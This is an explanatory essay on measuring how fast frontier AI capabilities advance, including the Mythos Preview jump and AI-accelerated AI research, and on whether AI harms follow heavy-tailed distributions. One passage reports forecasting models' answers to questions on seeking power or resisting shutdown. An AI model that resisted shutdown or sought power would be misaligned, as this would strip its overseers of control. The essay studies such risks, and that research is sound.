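Researchers can train a small network many times, changing one thing each time. They can't do this with the most capable commercial models, so they compare each release with earlier ones, usually by plotting results against release date. A jump on such a graph doesn't show that an ability appears at a certain model size, because the company may have changed the training compute, the data, the training method and how long the model works on each question between releases.

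When compute grows unevenly, performance can jump between releases even if it rises smoothly with compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a company that spreads a tenfold increase over four releases, multiplying its compute by about 1.8 each time, gains about 3 points per release. If it made the same increase in one release, it would gain about 12 points at once and seem to have made a breakthrough.

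Scores also depend on the test set-up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 test, according to ARC Prize, which runs it, but 99 per cent with a different "harness", the software that connects a model to the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI's announcement gave only the higher figure.

### Two ways to measure general progress

Any single test covers only a short stretch of progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones get nearly all of it right. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines results from more than fifty tests, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. It gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, so that

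expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI can put all the tests on one scale because some models have scores on several of them. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Steady progress on the index can look sudden on one test. If a test has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 140 scores 12 per cent, one at 150 scores 50 per cent and one at 160 scores 88 per cent. At 14 index points a year, the rise from 12 to 88 per cent takes about 17 months.

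METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a "time horizon". It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, ranging from steps that take a programmer a second to research problems on which experts get eight hours.

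The fitted curve is

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b is the steepness. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 hours, and an 80 per cent chance of success on one-hour tasks. That makes b about 0.5, so the curve implies a chance of roughly one in four on a 100-hour task. There is no task length at which the model abruptly stops coping.

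METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which is about a threefold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that after an update, the doubling time for models from 2024 onwards was about three and a half months, or about a tenfold increase each year.

Whether progress is accelerating depends partly on the scale. The time horizon grows exponentially in hours, but its logarithm rises in a nearly straight line. A sudden jump depends less on the scale, because it still stands out from the steps around it after the axis is smoothly stretched. The jump can also be measured by how many months ahead of the trend a model is.

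### A faster trend from 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The measures were the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a combined mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

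The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This penalises a curve that matches the past well but forecasts poorly. They also repeated the analysis with daily interpolated values, because otherwise a period with more frequent releases can look like a period of faster progress.

Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best. Reasoning models began with a one-off step up and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so the data do not establish the exact shape of the acceleration.

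In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rate of progress at 14 index points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The two trend lines were 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

After that step, the public frontier advanced steadily. Thirteen reasoning models each set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, and all were within about two points of the line fitted to their scores, the equivalent of two months' progress. Fitting the line to these same models makes them look more regular, but it could not have hidden a large leap.

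WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The analysis also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can automatically reward a model for being right. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

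Larger training runs alone do not explain this break well. They would move models further along the existing curve, whereas reasoning models started higher and followed a steeper one. Within a few months, developers had also begun to use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and to let models write out long reasoning before answering.

The effects of method and scale are not fully separate, however. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some innovations help more at higher levels of compute, and that changing the statistical assumptions can change some estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. The date of the break is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

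### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company gave it to selected organisations through an initiative called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software.

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch index, built mostly from internal tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical report released with it, the company fitted a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, scored 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

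Anthropic also looks for acceleration by splitting the trend at an earlier model and dividing the slope after the split by the slope before it, as hugobowne describes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Splitting at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gave a ratio of 1.9, while splitting at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave 4.3. Such a large difference is unsurprising because the second calculation estimates a yearly rate from about two months of progress.

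Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers several explanations for the jump, including that Anthropic was catching up. On Epoch AI's public index, Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the industry's trend and Opus 4.6 about 2 points below. Outside analysts converted Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and got about 161, when the trend was just under 160. Todd thinks this estimate may be slightly high. Mythos Preview may therefore have been a large advance for Anthropic but roughly on trend for the industry.

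Another possibility is that the jump came from an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times the size. If its training compute also rose fivefold, the release packed roughly a year of the industry's usual compute growth into one step. This would also explain why the cheaper Opus 4.7 stayed near the earlier trend. Todd could not rule out a lasting acceleration, but considered chance, catching up and a large training run more likely.

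METR's time-horizon measurements could not show whether frontier progress has been sudden. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

The jump is clearest in computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they were using results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests.

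Most of those tests measure exploit development, the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

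The surge in discoveries therefore fits gradual improvement combined with a sudden increase in spending. The advance in exploit development is harder to explain that way, though the lower end of the range, three months, is not far from GPT-5.5's lead. Either way, the advance gave defenders less time to prepare. A defender who relied on the trend would have expected this level of skill in about November 2026, but it arrived in April.

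Later releases do not show a series of similar jumps. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks. Claude Fable 5, released at the same time, scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's general index, half a point above the trend, and no model released in the following two months beat it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, one of the tests that had revealed Mythos Preview's lead, so the test can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

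The frontier then rose sharply. Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2, from November, at 174. Epoch AI's September trend gives about 168 for mid-November, with a 90 per cent range of 164 to 174. The figures are not fully comparable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the index moved to a new statistical model on 4 November, and GPT-4's score is now 122 instead of 126. A high score also does not guarantee useful work. Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on some of its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

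### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, each improvement can bring the next one sooner. Kolt and colleagues list this kind of self-reinforcing feedback among the signs of a complex system, and there is now some direct evidence of it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published monthly estimates of how much of its research and development Claude was doing. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task and rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full automation, which none reached. Claude was said to lead a task if it did most of it from a general request and a person approved the result. The share that Claude led rose from 1 per cent in March to 3 per cent in April, 12 in May, 14 in June, 22 in July and 26 in August.

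The rise from 3 to 12 per cent in one month may exaggerate the change. A task counts only once it passes the cutoff for "led", so many small improvements can make the share jump, just as test scores can jump under exact-match scoring. Claude also produced the ratings, though they matched staff ratings exactly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent between two members of staff.

AI can lead much of the work of AI research without being able to replace the researchers. Globaia reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI rated how much AI typically does in 62 tasks that make up the work of researchers and engineers at leading AI companies. According to these ratings, which Epoch AI describes as best guesses, AI already led the writing of code and the launching of training runs, but people still chose what to work on and how to allocate computing power. Feedback can still occur without full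 automation, because an assistant that writes code and launches runs can speed up the people who supply the ideas.

METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's index, the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

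Smooth scaling with uneven compute does not explain this pattern. The pattern also changes how the Mythos jump looks. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace, but says that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. When a company delays the release of a trained model, the public may see months of progress at once.

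There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. When METR included other companies' models in the trend, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, so some of Anthropic's gain may have been catching up. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

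Staff surveys give much higher figures, but these are for individual productivity. In October, employees using the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing. Faster researchers also still have to wait for experiments to run. Anthropic's estimates implied that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold increase in productivity, whereas Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that fivefold would be enough.

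One can compare these estimates by assuming that progress speeds up as a fixed power k of productivity:

speed-up of progress = (increase in productivity)^k

Anthropic's estimate puts k at 0.19 and Redwood Research's puts it at 0.43. At those values, a true twelvefold increase would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9. Kwa (2026) inferred from the amount of code Anthropic produced that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output by the second quarter of 2026, though not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree. A doubling would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

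Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, it may have been a one-time gain. Suppose that progress now runs at twice its old pace. In one case it stays there. In the other, the pace doubles again whenever the models have gained what used to be two years of progress. If x is the progress made so far, measured in years at the old pace, the pace in the second case is

pace = 2 × 2^(x/2)

| Months from now | Progress if the pace stays constant (old years) | Progress with feedback (old years) | Difference, at 15 index points per old year |
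|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.7 points |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3 points |
| 9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 9 points |
| 12 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 21 points |

The 90 per cent range for a single leading model on Epoch AI's index is about 6 points wide, so a 0.7-point difference would be undetectable and a 3-point difference would be hard to detect. The feedback formula reaches infinity after about 17 months, so something, such as a shortage of chips or of time for experiments, would have to slow the process before then. METR saw no clear sign of such a limit in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment.

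The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put METR's findings into its own, more detailed model. The model projects that if the current pace holds, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, it will equal four to five years. Three months earlier, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of a pace as fast as METR found below 4 per cent.

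## Are the harms from AI heavy-tailed?

How suddenly an AI ability appears does not determine how much harm it does, so the distribution of harm is a separate question from the pace of progress. Kolt and colleagues describe how AI could fail catastrophically, but they have no data on how often harms of different sizes occur. Other researchers have investigated this using model outputs, insurance claims, news reports and expert judgment.

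People who call AI risk heavy-tailed may mean that a few rare outputs account for most of a model's risk, that a few incidents account for most of the losses, or that possible catastrophes account for most of the expected harm. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents a year that cost $1 million each, and that there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The incidents cost $1 billion a year and the catastrophe adds an expected $10 billion, so the catastrophe accounts for most of the expected harm even though losses come in only two sizes and follow no power law. Similarly, a handful of queries could produce nearly all of a model's harmful answers even if every harmful answer did equal damage.

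### Rare outputs

A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries will almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 queries, but it will give many harmful answers a day once it handles billions of queries daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a test in which none occurs.

Researchers can measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will be harmful. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries, the probability is 0.0001, but a tester who asks only once will probably record the query as safe. PassUntil uses the same idea to measure success rates too low for ordinary tests to detect.

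Much of the risk often comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. To estimate how extreme, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the scores have the shape known as Gumbel. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of probabilities, the line means that

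−ln(p) = C/n^s

Here one query in n has an elicitation probability above p, and C and s are constants to fit. Suppose testers find that p is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of p has gone from −6 to −4, so its magnitude has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in n will shrink the remaining magnitude by a third.

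| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | forecast |

A tester who took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one. With a million queries, the chance would be about 74 per cent. The worst 0.1 per cent of queries account for about 90 per cent of the expected harmful answers.

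To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, all designed to get instructions for making it. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must often have been off by a factor of thousands. Fitting a log-normal curve to all the queries, instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were off by a factor of about 250 on average. These forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method.

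Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a key piece of information. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, where the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average. A model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it would do in practice.

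The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating a thousand times further. The method also assumes that later queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when an attack fails.

This is good evidence that a small share of queries can produce most of a model's harmful answers, but it isn't evidence that harm is heavy-tailed. Like a scaling law, the formula is a power-law relation between two quantities. An elicitation probability can't exceed 1, and the method counts harmful answers without measuring the damage they do.

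### How a threshold could produce a heavy tail

A system near a critical point could have heavy-tailed losses even if nothing that affects it is heavy-tailed. Let x be the system's distance from the threshold, and suppose the damage grows without limit as x shrinks:

damage = c/x^k

where c and k are positive constants. The damage exceeds some amount d whenever

x < (c/d)^(1/k)

If the system wanders smoothly near the threshold, it is about equally likely to be at any small distance. The chance that x falls below a small value is then proportional to that value, so

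P(damage > d) ∝ d^(−1/k)

This is a power law with tail exponent 1/k. When k is 1, halving the distance doubles the damage. Damage ten times as large is then a tenth as likely, and the mean is infinite. When k is 2, damage ten times as large is about a third as likely. When k is one half, it is a hundredth as likely and the mean is finite.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system with a control parameter that fluctuates at random around a critical threshold. Below the threshold, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant state, with a loss that increases with the distance of the jump. Perrier concludes that the chance of a very large loss is essentially the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

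The conclusion depends on the assumption that, past the threshold, the jump grows without limit as the parameter gets closer to it. Perrier's worked example is instead a fold, a standard form from catastrophe theory, which studies how smooth changes can cause sudden jumps. In this fold, the new state is proportional to the square root of the distance past the threshold, so it is smallest at the threshold and the largest losses occur far beyond it. How often they occur depends on how far the parameter moves past the threshold. If the parameter follows a normal curve and the loss is proportional to the new state, huge losses are even rarer than they would be if the losses themselves followed a normal curve. Perrier's equations include both cases, but only the one in which the jump grows without limit turns ordinary fluctuations into a power law.

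A sudden change in an AI system is therefore not enough to make losses heavy-tailed. If every crossing of the critical threshold cost $1 billion, the losses would have no tail, however abrupt the change. Researchers would have to identify a control parameter in a real AI system and show that damage rises steeply near its critical value. Perrier suggests computing power or the intensity of attacks as candidates for this parameter, and says the choice is still open.

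Another of Perrier's papers, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), takes a more practical approach. To model failures of an AI-driven warehouse robot, one could start with data on ordinary robots and add a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts would choose that probability and the heaviness of the tail, and both could be adjusted once there were enough data. This could be useful for planning, but it isn't evidence that harms from AI are heavy-tailed, because the modeller assumes the heavy tail.

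### Incidents and insurance

Several organisations keep databases of reported harms from AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists the three that researchers cite most: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC repository. They rely on publicly reported incidents, which they sort by type of harm.

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) fitted a power law to a much larger collection of incidents. They used language models to find reports of AI incidents in hundreds of millions of news articles, then grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents. About 30 per cent of the incidents had a single report, the average number of reports per incident was 4.87, and the largest incident had 151. The fitted exponent was about 2.53. If it describes the probability density, as is conventional, the corresponding tail exponent is 1.53.

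The number of reports in a group measures publicity, and an embarrassing chatbot may get more coverage than an expensive billing error. The distribution of publicity also depends on how the researchers grouped the reports. They required every report in a group to match every other. Under a looser rule, one group contained more than 260,000 reports. Their program also looked for at most 150 matches per report with each of its two search methods, which may be why the largest group has 151.

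*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that AI incidents grew more slowly than AI use between 2023 and 2025. Its incident index, which combines public incident reports, lawsuits and disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, rose to 3.8 times its 2023 level. Its index of use, based on users, messages, computation and company spending, rose to 19 times its 2023 level. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 per cent.

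The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and it fell in 44 of them, but there were only three annual data points. The incident index also mixes actual harm with misuse that companies blocked. In the one comparison that used a single company's data for both incidents and usage, OpenAI's moderation actions rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 and messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 per cent.

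Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, alleging that it had lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false claims from Google's AI search feature. Families have since filed wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

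These are examples rather than a statistical trend, and the largest loss would tend to grow with the number of incidents even if the distribution had not changed. With 3.8 times as many incidents, the largest loss would typically be about 3.8 times as large if the tail exponent a is 1, and about twice as large if it is 2. That is far too little to explain the difference between a refund and a lost contract worth millions, but the examples were chosen to illustrate the increase. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers and insurers make little effort to control the largest risks.

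Whether AI harms are heavy-tailed matters to insurers because they depend on losses averaging out. If the tail is heavy enough, one loss can exceed the premiums from every other policy, and selling more policies increases an insurer's risk faster than its funds. The risk is greater because many customers rely on the same suppliers. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

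### A comparison with cyber losses

Insurers have better data on a related risk, cyber incidents. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studied cyber-insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each affected at least two organisations, including four that cost about $1 billion or more. Insurance claims don't show the full economic loss, so the paper measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in the data from that year.

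A power law with a tail exponent of 0.74 was a plausible fit for the larger events. At that exponent, an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times less likely, and the fitted curve has an infinite mean. The largest event in the data was the MOVEit breach of 2023. If the curve holds beyond the data, an event 100 times that size would happen about once in 206 years and cost around $200 billion.

That estimate is very uncertain. Henderson and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times, and the standard deviation of the waiting time across those samples was 621 years, three times the average. A log-normal curve fitted slightly better than the power law, though the difference was not statistically significant. Extreme values eventually become much rarer under a log-normal curve than under a power law, and Henderson and colleagues used the power law because they wanted to estimate a worst case.

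The exponent of 0.74 also describes the number of victims, not the loss in dollars. If large events cost less per victim, so that the total loss grows as the number of victims to the power 0.7, the tail exponent for losses is 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06. That is above 1, so the mean loss is finite. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record does fall as data breaches get larger.

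Cyber losses suggest that failures in connected software can have a very heavy tail. They can't be used to estimate the tail exponent for AI, which also causes harm in ways that have little to do with hacking. The claims data also end in 2024, before models such as Claude Mythos Preview could develop attacks on their own.

### Why a short record cannot settle the matter

Even an accurate list of AI losses would have to be long. The standard estimate of a tail exponent has a margin of error that depends on the number n of losses above the point where the power law begins:

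standard error ≈ a/√n

Henderson and colleagues cite 24 cyber catastrophes in the past 30 years. With that many losses, an estimated tail exponent of 1.0 has a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.6 to 1.4. The mean loss is infinite at the lower end, where the largest events account for nearly all of the total loss, and finite at the upper end. Narrowing the range to 0.9 to 1.1 would require almost 400 large losses.

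Distinguishing a power law from a log-normal distribution is even harder, because the two can be nearly identical over the range of the data. The table compares a power law (tail exponent of 1) to a log-normal distribution (median loss of about $180 and standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten).

| Loss | Chance that a loss over $1 million is at least this large: power law | The same chance: log-normal |
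|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 |
| $100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 98 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 52,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2.3 million |

An insurer with records of 100 losses over $1 million would expect 10 to exceed $10 million under the power law and 12 under the log-normal. Under either, it would expect one to exceed $100 million. The insurer could not tell from these records which curve was right, although a $100 billion loss is 23 times as likely under the power law.

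Selective reporting distorts the tail exponent. If the true exponent is a, and the chance that a loss becomes public is proportional to its size raised to the power r, the public record will have an exponent of a − r. For example, if a is 1.5 and r is 0.5, the record will show an exponent of 1, and a distribution with a finite mean will seem to have an infinite one. Secrecy can have the opposite effect. Trout and colleagues note that companies have reason to hide their AI failures. If they hide the largest ones most carefully, the tail will look thinner than it is.

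The size of a loss is often uncertain even when the event is well known. Henderson and colleagues use an estimate of $1.7 billion for the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to a security product disabled computers around the world. Trout and colleagues put the losses in the United States alone at tens of billions of dollars. The two figures may count different things, but a tenfold disagreement about one of the largest events can considerably change the tail of a fitted loss distribution.

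The technology is also changing as the record grows. A list of losses from 2023 to 2026 includes those from both simple chatbots and agents that can work for hours. That mix of systems will not recur, and waiting for a longer list would not solve this problem.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe

Losses can't show how much of the expected harm comes from catastrophe, so researchers have asked experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion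 in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

Assuming organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures, both fell to about 12 per cent, and the averages for all 24 risks were still at least 5 per cent.

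Taken literally, these figures would mean that catastrophe accounts for most of the expected financial loss. A 10 per cent chance of losing at least $100 billion contributes at least $10 billion. The next level down has an upper limit of $10 billion, so the remaining 90 per cent of outcomes could contribute at most $9 billion.

But a catastrophe on this scale could be the sum of many small harms rather than a single extreme event. The experts rated the total harm from each risk over five years, and the risks included fraud, false information, unemployment and environmental damage. Millions of small frauds could add up to $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. The threshold also covers very different outcomes. Henderson and colleagues count five natural disasters in the past 20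 years that cost over $100 billion, whereas an event that kills a million people is much rarer.

The averages may also conceal sharp disagreement. If 80 experts put the chance at 1 per cent and 20 put it at 50 per cent, the average is 10.8 per cent, which is far from either group's estimate. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed most on the probability of catastrophe, but they don't say in their main results how much a minority with high estimates raised the averages. The probabilities also can't be combined as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but these risks overlap, and nobody asked the experts for a combined figure.

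The experts had no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. The results are hard to compare because the tournaments used much stricter definitions of catastrophe, one of which required 800 million deaths.

Estimates like these can show what specialists believe, including which risks worry them most and how much they think precautions would help. Repeating the survey can show how those opinions change. Researchers can't treat the answers as frequencies of real events without evidence that the experts' past probabilities matched what happened. They also can't estimate a tail exponent from the answers, because the survey's top level groups a $100 billion loss with a $10 trillion one.

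### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Surveys also cover only the dangers that someone thought to include. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend the list. One team writes a detailed account of a possible AI catastrophe, including who does what and what might have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. An agency combines these estimates with those for past events, publishes the result and commissions another scenario.

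The method has a precedent in terrorism insurance. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The program specified the street corner, the time and the wind speed.

For each scenario, the expected yearly loss is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. An event that happens once in 500 years and costs $50 billion adds $100 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't write scenarios but notices each danger with some probability π. On average, that analyst underestimates the yearly loss by

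(1 − π) × frequency × average cost

If π is 0.3, the shortfall in the example is $70 million a year.

Detailed scenarios could also reduce exaggerated fears, because underwriters have to estimate the probability and cost of a specific event instead of reacting to a vague prospect of doom. Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write the scenarios to work independently of the underwriters, so that a team attached to its story doesn't also estimate how likely it is.

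The calculation assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have never happened. If the underwriters consistently overestimate the risk, every new scenario increases the error in the total. If two scenarios describe the same danger, it would also be counted twice.

The assumption in Carpenter and colleagues' method that matters most for heavy tails is that losses have a finite mean and a moment-generating function, which normally excludes power-law tails. They note that related models can handle more extreme losses. The version they present can improve the list of catastrophes and the estimate of the average loss from each, but it relies on an assumption about how heavy the tail is.

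### The case for bounded harm

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the speed at which people adopt AI limits the damage it can do. They compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to exploit fully because they had to reorganise around it. Hospitals, power companies and other organisations where mistakes can do serious harm tend to adopt new systems especially slowly. A faulty system will therefore usually cause small accidents, which regulators and companies can learn from, before anyone relies on it for something larger.

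They also stress defences outside the model, arguing that a dangerous output is only one step towards harm and that the other steps offer chances to stop it. A convincing phishing email does little harm if the email service blocks it or the victim's browser refuses to open the link. Attackers can use AI to find software flaws, but so can the people who fix them.

Henderson and colleagues present some evidence that people's reactions can limit large losses. During the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, companies that had heard about the growing number of victims switched off their computers before the malware reached them. In a comparison of 61 Covid-19 models, those that accounted for people becoming more careful as deaths rose produced better forecasts. A curve fitted to small events, which end before anyone reacts, may therefore overestimate the largest ones.

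Slow adoption offers less protection against misuse, because an attack can harm people who have never adopted AI. Use is also growing quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, company spending on access to leading models rose 25-fold between 2023 and 2025. Much of this spending may be on tasks where errors do little harm, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor. But three suppliers provide most of the models, so a fault could still affect many organisations, even if each had adopted AI cautiously.

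Defences have weaknesses of their own. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, began with an update to a security product. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair their software first, the kind of response Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But this worked only because the company knew what the model could do and chose to wait.

Harm is also limited by how many people and how much property there are, but that limit is very high. Trout and colleagues put US losses from the Covid-19 pandemic at about $20 trillion. Suppose that losses from AI range from $1 million to $1 trillion and follow a power law with the exponent of 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues found for cyber victims. The average loss is then about $100 million. Only about one loss in 6,000 exceeds $100 billion, but those losses make up 46 per cent of the expected total. With an exponent of 1.5 and the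 same range, losses above $100 billion make up 0.2 per cent of the expected total.

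## Do interacting AI systems produce feedback and cascades?

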